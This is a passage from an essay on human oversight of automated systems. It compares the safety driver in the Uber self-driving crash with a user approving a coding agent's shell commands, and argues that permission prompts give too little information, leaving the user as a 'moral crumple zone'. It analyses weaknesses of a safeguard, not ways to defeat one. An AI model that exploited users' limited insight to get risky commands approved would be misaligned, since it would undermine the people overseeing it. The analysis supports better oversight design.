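| Causal power | Strong until the last second or two, then almost none | Strong before approval, since a refusal stops the command; often weak afterwards |
| Epistemic access | Clear view of Herzberg if she looked, but no sign that the software was failing | Sees the text of the command, but may not know what it does or what led to it |
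| Self-control | Rested and apparently sober, but doing a task that wears down attention | Usually good at first, worse after many prompts |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful, if she was watching the show | Wants the project to succeed, but also wants to get back to other work |

Vasquez mainly lacked the last two. If she was watching the show, she wasn't doing what the role required, and the job made it hard to stay attentive for hours even for someone who tried. A live check of where the operator is looking addresses this, as does a second person in the car. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds that designers can't stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but that more satisfying work may encourage better intentions. A better display would have helped Vasquez only if it had also got her to look up.

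The user mainly lacks epistemic access. They could read every word of "python3 setup.py" and still not know what the file does, so checking where they are looking would do little. They need an account of the file's effects, or the time and skill to inspect it.

The concept of a moral crumple zone therefore fits this user better than it fits Vasquez. She could have seen the danger by looking at the road, but the user can read the command and still not see any danger. The user can refuse any command they don't understand, and usually has more than a few seconds to decide. But someone who refused every unfamiliar command would get little work out of the agent, and the prompt doesn't show which ones are worth refusing. If the file deletes the wrong table, the log will show that the user approved the command, but not how little information the prompt gave them.
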